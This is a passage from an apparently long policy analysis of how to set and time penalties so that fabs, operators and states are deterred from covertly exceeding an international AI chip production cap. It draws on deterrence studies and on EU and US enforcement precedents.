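The table repeats the earlier calculations with λ at 0.25, changing only ρ. The fab gains $25,000 on each chip it sells.

| ρ (illustration) | Operator's fine, δ = 0.35 | Operator's fine, δ = 0.05 | Fine for a fab that sells the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $34,200 | $69,200 | $33,200 |
| 0.10 | $40,300 | $76,900 | $42,700 |
| 0.15 | $46,800 | $85,200 | $54,000 |
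| 0.20 | $53,700 | $94,000 | $67,100 |
| 0.30 | $69,000 | $113,600 | $100,200 |

Between the lowest and highest rates, the fab's fine triples, while the operator's fine doubles for the fast-depreciating chip and rises by 64 per cent for the slow-depreciating one. A higher ρ reduces the present value of the penalty for both. It also reduces the present value of the operator's gain, because the operator has to wait for its earnings, while the fab is paid at once.

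For the slow-depreciating chip, these two effects almost cancel during the wait for discovery. If the operator paid on the day of the finding, its fine would be between $62,000 and $63,500 at every rate in the table. Nearly all of the increase comes from the two years between the finding and the payment. Shortening that interval would make the schedule less sensitive to a wrong guess about ρ.

Paying a fine in instalments has the opposite effect, because a company discounts the last payments most, just as offenders in Polinsky and Shavell's example discount the last years of a prison term. If a company pays its fine evenly over ten years, the fine's present value when payments begin is 79 per cent of its face value when ρ is 0.05, but 32 per cent when ρ is 0.30.

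### An agreement that may not last

A cheater may also expect the agreement to end before anyone collects the penalty. Let the collapse rate, κ, be the chance per year that this happens. The cheater then pays only if inspectors find the violation before the collapse and the agreement survives the enforcement delay as well. Each dollar of the fine is worth

λ/(λ+ρ+κ) × e^(−(ρ+κ)τ)

to the cheater today. The collapse rate reduces the penalty exactly as a higher discount rate would, but it doesn't touch the money that a fab has already received from a sale.

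| κ (illustration, ρ = 0.10) | Average life of the agreement | Chance that the fab ever pays | Fine for a fab that sells the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No end expected | 100% | $42,700 |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 75% | $54,000 |
| 0.10 | 10 years | 58% | $67,100 |
| 0.20 | 5 years | 37% | $100,200 |
| 0.30 | 3.3 years | 25% | $144,700 |

The effect on an operator that keeps its chips is less clear, because a collapse would end the risk of seizure but also the cap that keeps rents high. If these two effects cancel out, leaving the gain unchanged, a κ of 0.10 raises the operator's required fine from $40,300 to $63,300 for the fast-depreciating chip and from $76,900 to $120,800 for the slow one. If rents stayed high after the collapse, the required fines would be $68,600 and $165,600, respectively.

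Past agreements give little guidance on κ. The treaty between Washington and Moscow banning intermediate-range missiles lasted from 1988 to 2019, while the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years. If the first lifespan were typical, κ would be about 0.03; if the second were, it would be about 0.35. An agreement led by two countries, as in the MIRI draft, would probably end if either left. If each had a 5 per cent chance of leaving in any year, κ would be about 0.10. But deterrence depends on what the cheater believes κ to be, so a public threat to withdraw could weaken every penalty in the schedule even if no country left.

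To cancel the effect of κ, the interest rate would have to be ρ + κ. Interest at the cheater's own discount rate would not be enough, because a collapse would eliminate the interest along with the fine. Lenders charge more to borrowers who may go bankrupt for the same reason.

When the cheater is a state, detecting the violation might itself cause the agreement to collapse. The state would then escape the fine but lose the limits on its rival's production. That loss could strongly deter a state that values those limits, but not one that already wants to leave.

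### Expecting very capable AI soon

A cheater that believes very capable AI is near is also less deterred by late penalties. It may expect to become too powerful for anyone to punish, or it may expect so much economic growth that a fine fixed in today's dollars will hardly matter. In both cases it ignores penalties that would come after the AI arrives.

If the cheater thinks there is a 10 per cent chance each year of AI arriving that would make later fines irrelevant, the effect on the penalty is the same as adding 0.10 to κ. The effect is more abrupt if the cheater has a particular date in mind. With ρ at 0.10 and no other risk of collapse, deterring the cheater in the fab example would take a fine of $45,500 if it expected such AI in ten years, $65,800 for five years and $144,800 for three. If it expected the AI within two years, no fine would work, because even if the violation were found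 on the first day, the payment would come too late to matter.

This belief can be harder to counter than doubts about the agreement, because it may also increase the gain from cheating. A state that expects the leading AI developer to dominate the world will value extra chips far above their market price. An effective cap should push the expected date back, but a state that suspects its rivals of cheating too might not believe the cap is effective.

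### Does delay weaken deterrence in practice?

These calculations assume that people fear a penalty less if it comes later. Most of the crime researchers surveyed in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (Dušek and Traxler, 2024) agreed that swiftness matters, with 48 per cent thinking it plays a major role in deterrence and 24 per cent a minor one. But 35 per cent knew of no evidence about its effect, and 22 per cent called the evidence scarce.

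*Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea in a laboratory at Harvard with 296 students and non-students. Participants guessed which card a computer had drawn and earned more for a correct guess. Four times in 28 rounds, they could cheat by looking at the card, with a 25 per cent chance of getting caught. Those caught paid a fine as large as the prize for a correct guess and missed a round. Cheating still paid more on average than guessing. The experiment varied how soon participants learned whether they were caught and how soon the penalty followed.

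| News of being caught | Penalty after the news | Participants | Share of chances to cheat that they took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Immediate | 66 | 38.2% |
| Immediate | Two rounds later | 85 | 53.2% |
| Two rounds later | Immediate | 69 | 50.4% |
| Two rounds later | Two rounds later | 76 | 37.5% |

The longest delay deterred people about as well as no delay, while the intermediate delays led to more cheating. Dread might explain why a long wait can deter. *Dreading delayed punishment* (Jaynes and Wilson, 2022) suggests that people may prefer to get a punishment over with, and Buckenmaier and colleagues cite an experiment in which taxpayers complied more when they had to wait for the result of an audit. But dread should also have reduced cheating when only the news came late, and cheating did not fall. The result fits neither discounting nor dread, and the groups were small, so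 it needs to be replicated before anyone designs a penalty around it.

The experiment also hardly tests discounting, because Buckenmaier and colleagues designed it to keep discounting out of the results. Each session lasted about 45 minutes and participants received all their money at the end, so a delayed fine cost them as much as an immediate one.

Dušek and Traxler studied speeding tickets on real roads near Prague. Approvals and staff shortages delayed some tickets by up to three months when a town launched a speed camera system, which created a natural experiment with 14,250 tickets. The researchers later randomized the processing order of another 11,250, so that some went out within four days and others typically after two to four weeks. Drivers who received a ticket became 34 to 44 per cent less likely to speed, and the effect lasted. The researchers found no robust difference in effect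 between prompt and late tickets.

Discounting would also have predicted little difference. Even at a ρ of 0.30, a three-month delay reduces the value of a fine by only 7 per cent, or about $3 on the usual fine of $40. In the one-chip model, delay reduces the fine's value by 42 per cent at a ρ of just 0.10. The study also measures how drivers behave after they get a ticket, and doesn't test whether expecting a late ticket makes people more likely to speed.

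Delay did make drivers less likely to pay on time, by 7 to 9 per cent when their ticket went out four or more weeks after the offence. Dušek and Traxler think that a late ticket makes drivers doubt that the authority will pursue unpaid fines. Similarly, if the first case under a chip cap takes years, other cheaters may raise their estimates of κ.

Other field evidence is mixed. Dušek and Traxler cite one study that links slower courts to more crime across Italian regions, and another in which faster criminal procedure in the Czech Republic had only weak effects on burglary and embezzlement. A Hawaiian probation programme that punished violations immediately had encouraging results, but it also changed the certainty and severity of punishment. Later trials elsewhere failed to reproduce those results.

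The best evidence that offenders discount the future comes from Italy, which released more than 20,000 prisoners in 2006. Anyone who reoffended would have to serve the rest of the old sentence on top of the new one. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore face different penalties for the same new crime, depending on when they had entered prison. Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2016), in *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence*, followed the released prisoners for 17 months, during which about 22 per cent returned to prison. A longer threatened sentence reduced reoffending, but each extra month had less effect than the one before. From this decline, the researchers estimated that offenders gave each further year of prison 74 per cent of the weight of the year before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 65 to 83 per cent.

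That is a ρ of about 0.30, the top of the range in the fine table. But the weight varied widely between groups. It was 92 per cent for people convicted of organizing prostitution, which resembles running a business, and 89 per cent for those with at least 13 years of education. These weights correspond to a ρ of 0.08 and 0.12, close to the rates for companies. At the other extreme, Mastrobuoni and Rivers cite a study of young offenders in Florida who barely reacted when they turned 18 and faced much harsher sentences, as if they ignored the future almost completely.

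### What carries over to firms and states

Students, drivers and prisoners make their own decisions, often quickly, and personally bear the penalty. A company considering covert production would have months to plan, lawyers to estimate the risks and a finance department that routinely discounts future payments. Gormsen and Huber report that roughly 90 per cent of large firms use discount rates in investment decisions, and that a firm invests less in the year after it raises its rate. This evidence concerns legal projects, but it is closer to the decision to build a covert fab than evidence from laboratory experiments or speed cameras. Dread probably matters less to a company than to a person, although an executive who fears prison might feel it.

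Evidence on states is much weaker, since none of these studies observed a government. A leader's deadline or doubts about the agreement could easily matter more than any ordinary discount rate, so an analyst should test a schedule against several values of κ and several deadlines instead of searching for one correct ρ for a state.

The experiments conflict with theory less than they appear to. The two that found no simple effect of delay used small sums and waits of minutes or months, while discounting matters most for large sums and waits of years. A careful analyst would therefore keep discounting when modeling companies but would not count dread as added deterrence, since nobody has shown that dread lasts for years or affects organizations.

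The consequences of a mistake also favour this choice. If the enforcer ignores delay and delay does weaken deterrence, a fab that gains $25,000 per chip faces a fine of $25,000 per chip when it should face at least $42,700, so cheating is profitable. Allowing for delay when it does not matter makes the fine higher than necessary, but this does little harm as long as inspectors rarely accuse an innocent fab and the fine is not so large that governments refuse to enforce it.

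For a company, a ρ of 0.15 and a κ of 0.10 would be a cautious starting point, though both values are illustrative. The fine for the fab that sells its chips is then about $82,400 per chip, nearly twice the figure at a ρ of 0.10 with no risk of collapse. The fab's doubt that the agreement will last accounts for more than a third of the fine.

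## When the penalty should fall

The cautious fine of $82,400 per chip is calculated for a fab that pays two years after the finding. If the fab paid on the day of the finding, $50,000 per chip would be enough to deter it. An enforcer can shorten or offset the delay by taking money in advance, restricting a suspect while the case runs, or charging for late payment. The examples below return to the earlier baseline, in which λ is 0.25, ρ is 0.10, the enforcement delay is two years, and nobody expects the agreement to collapse. The fab gains $25,000 on each covert chip it sells for $30,000. All these values are illustrative.

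### Deposits

Each fab could pay a deposit when the cap takes effect and lose it if inspectors establish a violation. This removes the enforcement delay, so the fine needed per chip falls from $42,700 to $35,000. For a covert line making 10,000 chips a year, the single fine for the whole scheme falls from $1.22 billion to $1 billion.

The greater benefit of a deposit may be that payment is certain. If a fab thinks its government is only 50% likely to make it pay, a fine collected afterwards has to double to $2.44 billion, while the deposit can stay at $1 billion.

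Honest fabs bear the cost of the deposit, because they have to leave their money in the account for as long as the agreement lasts. If the account pays 4 per cent interest and the fab's investors require 10 per cent, a $1 billion deposit costs the fab $60 million a year. That is $60 per chip for a fab that makes a million accelerators a year, but $1,200 per chip for one that makes 50,000. A bank guarantee would free the fab's cash in return for a fee, although the bank might not pay if its own government told it not to.

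A deposit can also be worth less to the fab than its face value. A fab that expects to get its $1 billion back in ten years, with 4 per cent interest paid each year until then, values that claim at about $620 million, so forfeiture would cost it only that much. The enforcer can raise the loss to the full $1 billion by requiring the fab to replace the forfeited deposit before it makes any more chips.

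A fixed deposit has the same weakness as a fixed fine, because once a fab has done enough to lose the deposit, it has little reason to stop. The deposit therefore works better as an advance payment towards a fine per chip.

Deposits are harder to arrange for states. Neither the United States nor China would willingly pay into an account that the other controls, and the accused country could block forfeiture if it required consensus. A neutral holder that paid out when inspectors found a violation would avoid this veto, if both countries could agree on one. Another option is to withdraw benefits that a state already receives. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting countries to their agreement with security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Other parties could suspend that access on the day of a finding, without having to collect a payment.

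A fab could also forfeit part of its deposit for lesser offences that inspectors can prove quickly. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard storage tank with a 10 per cent chance of causing $10 million of harm. Fining the owner $1 million for using the tank deters as much as a $10 million fine after a spill, and the owner is more likely to be able to pay it. Under a chip cap, a fab could lose a small part of its deposit for a broken seal or missing production data, without inspectors having to prove covert production.

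### Measures on suspicion

Suppose, as before, that the first signal, firm suspicion and the official finding each take a third of the four-year detection lag, or 16 months. If inspectors could stop a covert line as soon as they firmly suspected it, the line would run for 32 months on average instead of 48. It would make about 26,700 chips instead of 40,000, and the single fine needed to deter the scheme would fall by 29 per cent.

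One way to stop covert production is to freeze a fab's new allocations, meaning its next share of the cap and the memory and materials that go with it. A freeze would do little against a secret fab with its own suppliers. At a declared fab, it would cut off lawful production as well as the covert line, which is why a false accusation can do so much harm.

Suppose the plant lawfully makes 100,000 accelerators a year and also earns $25,000 on each. A 16-month freeze would cost it $3.3 billion if it could never catch up on the lost production. If it were innocent and could catch up later, it would lose only the time value of the delay, about $0.4 billion. If it were guilty, the freeze would prevent about $0.33 billion of covert profit. If the other parties value stopping the covert chips at that amount, they should impose a freeze without a right to catch up only when they are at least 91 per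 cent sure of guilt. With a right to catch up, 56 per cent is enough. They would presumably accept a lower probability if they feared what the chips could do.

The European Commission has a similar power under EU competition law but rarely uses it. For the Commission to use it, the case must be urgent, competition must be at risk of serious and irreparable damage, and the Commission must have made a preliminary finding of a violation. In 2019 the Commission ordered the chip company Broadcom to end certain exclusivity practices during an investigation. This was the first such order at EU level in nearly 20 years, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2025).

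The Commission has considered making interim measures easier to impose. ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, opposes lower thresholds because they would lead to more orders against lawful conduct. Responses to a public consultation were mixed, according to MLex's *Revising keystone antitrust law gets ‘broad support,’ EU Commission says* (2026). Under the timetable in MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), member states would not agree on a new law before 2027, so the regulation in force since 2004 still applies.

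American chip controls place more of the risk of error on the company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, lists temporary export prohibitions among the Commerce Department's possible responses to evasion. It also narrows the ways some chip designers can overcome the presumptions that apply when fabs and packaging companies export advanced logic chips. Where a presumption applies, a slow inquiry delays the exporter's sales. A chip agreement could similarly establish a presumption that a gap in the memory count represents covert accelerators, and withhold new allocations until the fab explains the gap.

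Such a presumption would catch some honest fabs with poor records. Polinsky and Shavell show that mistakes also weaken deterrence, because a fab that may be penalised even if it complies has less to lose by cheating. Suppose inspectors investigate honest and cheating fabs equally often, wrongly clear 20 per cent of the cheating fabs and wrongly condemn 10 per cent of the honest ones. The extra penalty that a fab expects from cheating then shrinks by 30 per cent, and the fine has to rise from $42,700 to $61,100 to compensate. The effect is smaller if inspectors investigate honest fabs less often, as they should.

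A government might also accuse a rival's fab simply to interrupt its production. The agreement could discourage this by making a freeze expire after, say, six months unless inspectors find more evidence, and by requiring the accuser to compensate the fab's owner if the accusation turns out to be false.

### Collecting after a finding

The fine needed to deter a fab rises by about 10.5 per cent for each year between the finding and the payment. If the fab's operator also believes the agreement has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year, the fine needed rises by 22 per cent a year instead.

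The fab can influence how long this takes. If it owes $42,700 on each of 40,000 chips and the debt carries no interest, delaying payment by a year is worth about $160 million to it, so it could profitably spend much of that on lawyers to obtain the delay.

Interest removes this incentive if the rate is at least as high as the fab's discount rate. The basic fine also depends on when interest starts to run. Charging 10 per cent from the finding would lower the basic fine to $35,000, the same as with a deposit, because it offsets only the enforcement delay. Charging 10 per cent from the date of each sale would lower it to $25,000, which equals the gain. At 4 per cent from the date of sale, the basic fine would still have to be about $35,000.

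Interest compensates for late detection but not for violations that are never found. If one covert plant in five is undetectable, a fine equal to the $25,000 gain per chip plus full interest has an expected present value of $20,000. The fab would still expect to make $5,000 per chip, so the fine before interest has to be $31,250. An enforcer should therefore set the interest rate to offset delay and separately multiply the fine to account for the chance of escape.

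Appeals need not delay payment. Companies fined by the European Commission must pay or provide a bank guarantee while they appeal. Collecting early does little harm if courts seldom reduce the fines, and the European Commission's *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law* (2021) reports that over 90 per cent of their value survives appeal. A fab that wins its appeal should get its money back with interest at the same rate.

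The Commission also takes 10 per cent off a cartel fine if the company settles. Polinsky and Shavell warn that settlements weaken deterrence, because violators agree to them only when they expect to suffer less. In the chip example, a 10 per cent discount weakens deterrence about as much as one year of delay. The discount is worth offering if a settlement brings the payment forward by more than about a year.

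### Fines that grow with the length of the violation

Under the European Commission's 2006 guidelines, a cartel member's fine rises in proportion to its years of participation. Each year usually adds between 15 and 20 per cent of the company's sales of the affected product, normally measured in the last full year of the cartel. The Commission also adds a fixed entry fee to deter companies from trying even a short cartel.

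A cartel's duration affected its fine much less before 2006. Under the European Commission's 1998 guidelines, each year of a long cartel added at most 10 per cent to the amount set for the seriousness of the offence. Before other adjustments, the fine for an eight-year cartel could therefore be at most 1.8 times that amount, whereas the current formula multiplies the yearly charge by eight. The Commission changed the method because the old one produced fines that were too low for large companies in long-lasting cartels.

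A chip agreement could copy this structure but would need higher percentages. A covert line that sells 10,000 chips a year for four years has yearly sales of $300 million and gains $1 billion in total. Even at the highest rates, 30 per cent of yearly sales for each year and 25 per cent for the entry fee, the European formula gives a fine of only $435 million. Those rates suit cartels, which typically raised prices by 15 to 20 per cent in the OECD sample the Commission cites, whereas the gain on a covert chip in this example is 83 per cent of its price.

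European fines also have a ceiling of 10 per cent of the company's total turnover in the preceding business year, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2006). If a chip agreement used the same ceiling and a fine of $42,700 per chip, a company with $20 billion in turnover that made 10,000 covert chips a year would reach its $2 billion limit after 4.7 years. Each further year of production would bring in another $250 million without increasing the fine.

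A front company would reach its ceiling much sooner. With turnover of $300 million, it could owe at most $30 million, less than the fine on one month's output. The European Commission can base the ceiling on the whole group's turnover if a parent company had decisive influence over the violator. Polinsky and Shavell argue that whoever controls an agent should pay the part of a fine that the agent cannot. A chip agreement would need such a rule, and it might also have to count the turnover of customers or state owners that directed the scheme.

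A growing fine gives a fab reason to stop covert production, because the fine on each extra chip outweighs the gain. But it also makes past production more expensive to admit. The table assumes that the fab has just closed its covert line and that inspectors are still as likely as before to discover it.

| Years the line ran (illustration) | Fine if the fab confesses now | Expected cost of staying hidden | Value to the fab of halving λ |
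|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.43 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.06 billion |
| 4 | $1.71 billion | $1.00 billion | $0.22 billion |
| 8 | $3.42 billion | $2.00 billion | $0.44 billion |

Confessing after one year costs the fab $180 million more than staying hidden, and confessing after eight years costs $1.42 billion more. The fab would also spend up to $440 million to halve the chance of discovery, such as by destroying records or paying engineers to keep quiet. A fine meant to shorten violations can therefore keep past violations secret for longer.

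A discount for confessing can correct this. In the example, the fab is better off confessing if the discount is more than about 42 per cent. At exactly that discount it pays $25,000 per chip, which takes back its gain but not what it earned on that money in the meantime, so the penalty should include interest. The European Commission goes further and gives full immunity to the first cartel member that provides enough evidence. That makes sense when the evidence exposes several other companies. If a lone fab could get full immunity, it could make covert chips for years, then confess and keep all its gains.

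The enforcer could also increase the debt on past chips for each year that the fab conceals them. If the debt grew by more than about 16 per cent a year until the finding, confessing and paying at once would cost less than staying hidden, even without a discount. But if the fab thought there was a 10 per cent chance of collapse each year, the debt would have to grow by about 33 per cent a year. Any ceiling on the total would weaken the incentive to confess when the debt was largest.

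### How far back a penalty may reach

A look-back period limits how old a violation can be when the enforcer penalizes it. Suppose the fab pays for a covert chip only if inspectors find the violation within L years of making and selling it. The expected penalty from discoveries up to year L is a fraction

1 − e^(−(λ+ρ)L)

of what it would be without a limit. With a five-year period, this is 1 − e^(−1.75), or 0.83. The fine has to rise by about a fifth, from $42,700 to $51,700.

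| Look-back period (illustration) | Fine if λ = 0.1 | Fine if λ = 0.25 | Fine if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $61,100 | $42,700 | $33,600 |
| 10 years | $70,600 | $44,100 | $33,600 |
| 5 years | $96,600 | $51,700 | $33,700 |
| 2 years | $185,200 | $84,900 | $37,800 |

A five-year limit hardly matters if inspectors find violations within a year on average, but it raises the fine needed for deterrence by 58 per cent for a secret fab with a λ of 0.1. A ten-year limit is a reasonable compromise for declared fabs, because removing it would lower the fine by only another $1,400. The case for a longer period is stronger for secret fabs, although evidence becomes less reliable with age and an innocent company may no longer have the records to defend itself.

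A time limit can also make the discount for confessing ineffective. A fab that closed its line four years ago under a five-year limit has to stay hidden for only one more year. It would confess only for a discount of more than about 83 per cent, even if all its covert chips were made just before the closure.

When the limitation period starts matters as much as how many years it lasts. It can start separately for each chip, as in the table, or when the whole violation ends. Under the European rule, the Commission has five years from the end of a cartel to begin its investigation, so a cartel that is still running remains liable for its early years. A chip agreement could treat possession of an undeclared accelerator as a continuing violation, so the period would not start while the operator still had the chip.

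The clock also has to stop at some point, and stopping it early is better for deterrence. The finding against Syria came almost four years after Israel destroyed the reactor. If a five-year limit had run until the finding, Syria could have come close to escaping a penalty by obstructing inspectors. Under the European rule, the clock would have stopped when the investigation began.

In April 2024, the United States extended the statute of limitations for sanctions violations from five years to ten. According to *Guidance on Extension of Statute of Limitations* (2024), from OFAC, the Treasury office that enforces these sanctions, the new limit covers violations after 24 April 2019, because the limit on earlier ones had already expired. OFAC can meet the deadline by issuing a formal notice that a penalty is coming. It also planned to make companies keep records for ten years instead of five,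 without which the longer limit would have been much less useful. Since the change did not revive expired cases, parties to a chip cap would do better to choose a long period at the start than to extend a short one later.

The extension did not cover violations of the Export Control Reform Act, the main law behind American chip controls. In April 2026, two members of Congress proposed a ten-year limit for these violations too, arguing in *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026) that investigators need more time to untangle shell companies and long-running schemes. A committee voted 44 to 0 in favour that month, according to Congress Docket's *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2026). The limit was still five years on 7 August, when a Senate bill followed, *To provide for a ten-year statute of limitations for export control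 violations* (2026).

The World Anti-Doping Code lets authorities store athletes' samples for up to ten years and test them again with better methods. Retests of samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics uncovered more than 100 violations that the original tests had missed. The equivalent for chips would be to store production data, inspection images and a few dies from each batch. Better analysis might then raise λ for old violations, which would otherwise become harder to find as evidence disappeared. But this only works if someone collected the samples, so it suits declared fabs much better than secret ones.

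World Trade Organization (WTO) remedies generally do not cover past harm. A government that loses a dispute must end the violation within a reasonable period, with a guideline of at most 15 months. The winner may retaliate only if the loser still fails to comply, and only in proportion to the continuing harm. In 2000 a WTO panel called for the repayment of a past subsidy to an Australian leather company, but later panels have not followed it.

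Under a rule like this, the operator of a covert line making 10,000 chips a year would keep all of the expected gain up to discovery, about $714 million in present value, and might earn more during the period allowed for compliance. Governments may still ask for such a rule in a chip agreement because it would never penalize them for past violations.

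## Fines based on profit, sale value or harm

An enforcer that penalizes past production could base the fine on the fab's profit, the price of the chips or the harm they caused, and it could also seize the chips. The choice matters more when discovery comes late, because some of the evidence deteriorates much faster than the rest. The examples use the earlier illustrative baseline, in which λ is 0.25, ρ is 0.10 and the fab pays two years after the finding.

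### Taking back the profit

Disgorgement is an order to hand over the profits of a violation. It cannot deter by itself if some cheaters escape, because those who are caught lose only what they gained. If each covert fab earns its owner $1 billion in profit and inspectors catch six in ten, an owner can expect to gain $400 million on average and, apart from legal costs, cannot end up worse off than by obeying.

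Even if inspectors eventually caught every fab, late disgorgement would work like an interest-free loan. If a fab gains $25,000 from a chip, the repayment has an expected present value of about $14,600, so the fab keeps the equivalent of $10,400.

American courts have also limited disgorgement, mostly in cases the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, brought against fraudsters. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts the history in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). In *Kokesh* (2017), the Court held that disgorgement as the SEC then used it was a penalty, so a five-year time limit applied. Under such a limit, an operator whose covert production line gained $250 million a year for eight years would keep $750 million. In *Liu* (2020), the Court restricted disgorgement to net profits and required that the money be "awarded for victims". Congress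 then wrote disgorgement into the securities statute, with a limit of five or ten years depending on the violation.

In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the SEC did not have to show that investors had lost money in order to collect $4.1 million from Ongkaruck Sripetch, who had run schemes involving at least 20 penny-stock companies. A victim needs to show only that the wrongdoer interfered with a legally protected interest. In one of the precedents, a man ran a cave as a tourist attraction, although about a third of it lay under a neighbour's land. The neighbour could not get into the cave from that land, but the court in that case still awarded the neighbour a third of the profits.

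Countries that kept to a chip cap would be in much the same position as the neighbour. They might struggle to prove that covert chips had caused them any loss, but they could show that the cheater had violated their rights under the agreement. The SEC cases would not bind an international body, so they are useful only as a model. The Court has also not decided whether the SEC may seek disgorgement when it cannot feasibly pay the money to victims. That would be the normal situation under a chip cap, so the agreement should specify who receives the money.

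A more practical problem with the restriction to net profits is that the fab could deduct costs it would have paid anyway. Its accountants might assign $8,000 of plant and design costs to each covert chip. Its measured profit per chip would then fall from $25,000 to $17,000, and it would keep the $8,000 difference.

### What seizure recovers

An enforcer that seizes the chips does not need to calculate anyone's profit, but the chips lose value while it searches for them. The table shows the remaining value of a chip that was worth $30,000 when new.

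| Time from production to seizure (illustration) | δ = 0.35 | δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 70% ($21,100) | 95% ($28,500) |
| 2 years | 50% ($14,900) | 90% ($27,100) |
| 4 years | 25% ($7,400) | 82% ($24,600) |

For an operator that rents out its chips, the depreciation rate δ determines whether seizure or disgorgement takes more. If δ is 0.35, the chip that initially earns $20,000 a year has earned about $43,000 by the end of the fourth year and its future earnings are worth only $11,000, so seizing it then is a minor penalty. If δ is 0.05, the chip has earned $72,500 by then and its future earnings are worth $109,000, so seizure is the larger part of the penalty.

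Seizing chips deters an operator because of what the operator loses, regardless of what the enforcer gets for them. Selling the chips would add to the legal supply, so the enforcer would have to subtract them from the next year's production limit or destroy them instead. Destroying them brings in no money, but the operator loses just as much.

When chips are seized, stopping their further use can matter more than their resale value. Ten thousand four-year-old chips would sell for only about $74 million at the faster depreciation rate, but seizing them would deprive the operator of the whole cluster's computing power. Seizure would not take away any model the operator had already trained.

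Under the *Penalties* section of the U.S. Code, a person convicted of wilfully violating export-control law forfeits the exported items, the gross proceeds and any property used to commit the violation. Gross proceeds are easier to prove than net profits because the violator cannot deduct costs. A similar rule in a chip agreement could also cover the machines that made the chips, which would stop the fab from making more. U.S. officials can detain or seize controlled goods before a conviction, and the agreement should allow this too, because the chips may lose 30 per cent of their value each year.

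### Twice the sale value

The same section of the U.S. Code sets the maximum civil fine for each violation at the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed amount to $374,474 by January 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page. A fine set at twice the sale value does not depend on the fab's costs.

To test whether it would deter a covert fab, suppose a chip sells for $30,000 and production costs a fifth of that. The fab gains $24,000 and risks a fine of $60,000, which has an expected present value of

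$60,000 × λ/(λ + 0.10) × e^(−0.2).

The last two columns of the table show the smallest fine, as a multiple of the sale value, that would deter the fab. One uses the baseline assumptions, and the other uses more cautious ones: a ρ of 0.15 and a 10 per cent yearly chance that the agreement collapses.

| λ (illustration) | Present value of the $60,000 fine | Fab's expected result per chip | Multiple needed, baseline | Multiple needed, cautious |
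|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $35,100 | Loses $11,100 | 1.37 | 2.64 |
| 0.10 | $24,600 | Loses $600 | 1.95 | 4.62 |
| 0.05 | $16,400 | Gains $7,600 | 2.93 | 7.91 |

In the baseline, a fine of twice the sale value deters cheating comfortably at a detection rate of 0.25, barely at 0.10 and not at all at 0.05. At 0.10, cheating would become profitable if the chip cost $5,000 to make instead of $6,000, because the fab would then gain $25,000. It would also become profitable if one covert plant in five were undetectable, because the fine would then be worth less than $20,000. Under the cautious assumptions, the fine is too small at all three rates.

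A seller's profit cannot exceed the chip's price, so in the baseline a fine of twice the price deters the seller at any detection rate λ above about 0.16, whatever the chip cost to make. If a tighter cap raises the price, the fine rises too.

But a fine at the same multiple of sale value is much harsher on goods with thin margins. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023) describes a fine for selling about $1.1 billion of hard drives to Huawei without authorization. The bureau put the fine at more than twice Seagate's net profit on the sales, so the profit was less than $150 million. Twice the sale value would have been $2.2 billion, or more than 14 times the profit. For the covert chip, twice the sale value is only 2.5 times the profit, because the scarcity rent that makes covert chips attractive also raises their profit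 margin.

Tom's Hardware's *Seagate Hit with $300 Million Fine for Shipping 7.4 Million HDDs* reports that Seagate was also allowed to pay in quarterly instalments of $15 million over five years from October 2023. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the payments were worth about $184 million in early 2021, midway through the sales. If the profit was just under $150 million, a company would have expected a net gain if it thought its chance of having to pay was below about 80 per cent. Seagate had publicly announced that it would keep supplying Huawei, so the case does not show how a company behaves when it hopes to avoid detection.

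The government sometimes imposes the maximum. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) describes a penalty of twice the value of the chipmaking equipment that the company shipped to a blacklisted Chinese customer in 2021 and 2022, which was $126 million. But Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* calls this uncommon and says most settlements are lower, often much lower. Settlements could easily undo the formula's effect on a covert fab. In the baseline with a λ of 0.25, a fab would find cheating profitable if it expected to settle for less than about 68 per cent of the maximum.

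The official in charge of American export enforcement considers even the maximum fine too low, and told a congressional hearing that the penalties "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors" (Peters, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). A House bill, *H.R. 5853* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would raise the limit to four times the transaction value. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) approved it 44 to 0 in April, and a Senate version followed in June (BillTrack50, *US S4883*, 2026). In September, CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) described legislation to raise the fines as still pending. A fine of four times the sale value would deter the fab at all three detection rates in the baseline, but only at a rate of 0.25 under the cautious assumptions.

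Drafters who borrow the twice-value rule would have to define the transaction carefully. In April 2025, the South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine* reported that the rule could cost TSMC more than $1 billion for the dies that apparently reached Huawei. One researcher estimated that there were nearly 3 million dies. At twice the transaction value, a $1 billion fine would imply a price of about $170 per die, far below that of a finished accelerator. A covert fab could therefore reduce its fine by selling bare dies, or by selling chips at a low price to a sister company. To prevent this, the fine should be based on the market price of the finished accelerator.

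The definition of a violation can matter just as much. If every $30,000 chip counted as a separate violation, the maximum fine per chip would be the fixed amount of $374,474 instead of $60,000. For 10,000 chips, the maximum total would be $3.7 billion instead of $600 million.

Whatever the formula, a firm cannot pay more than its assets are worth.

### The case for measuring harm

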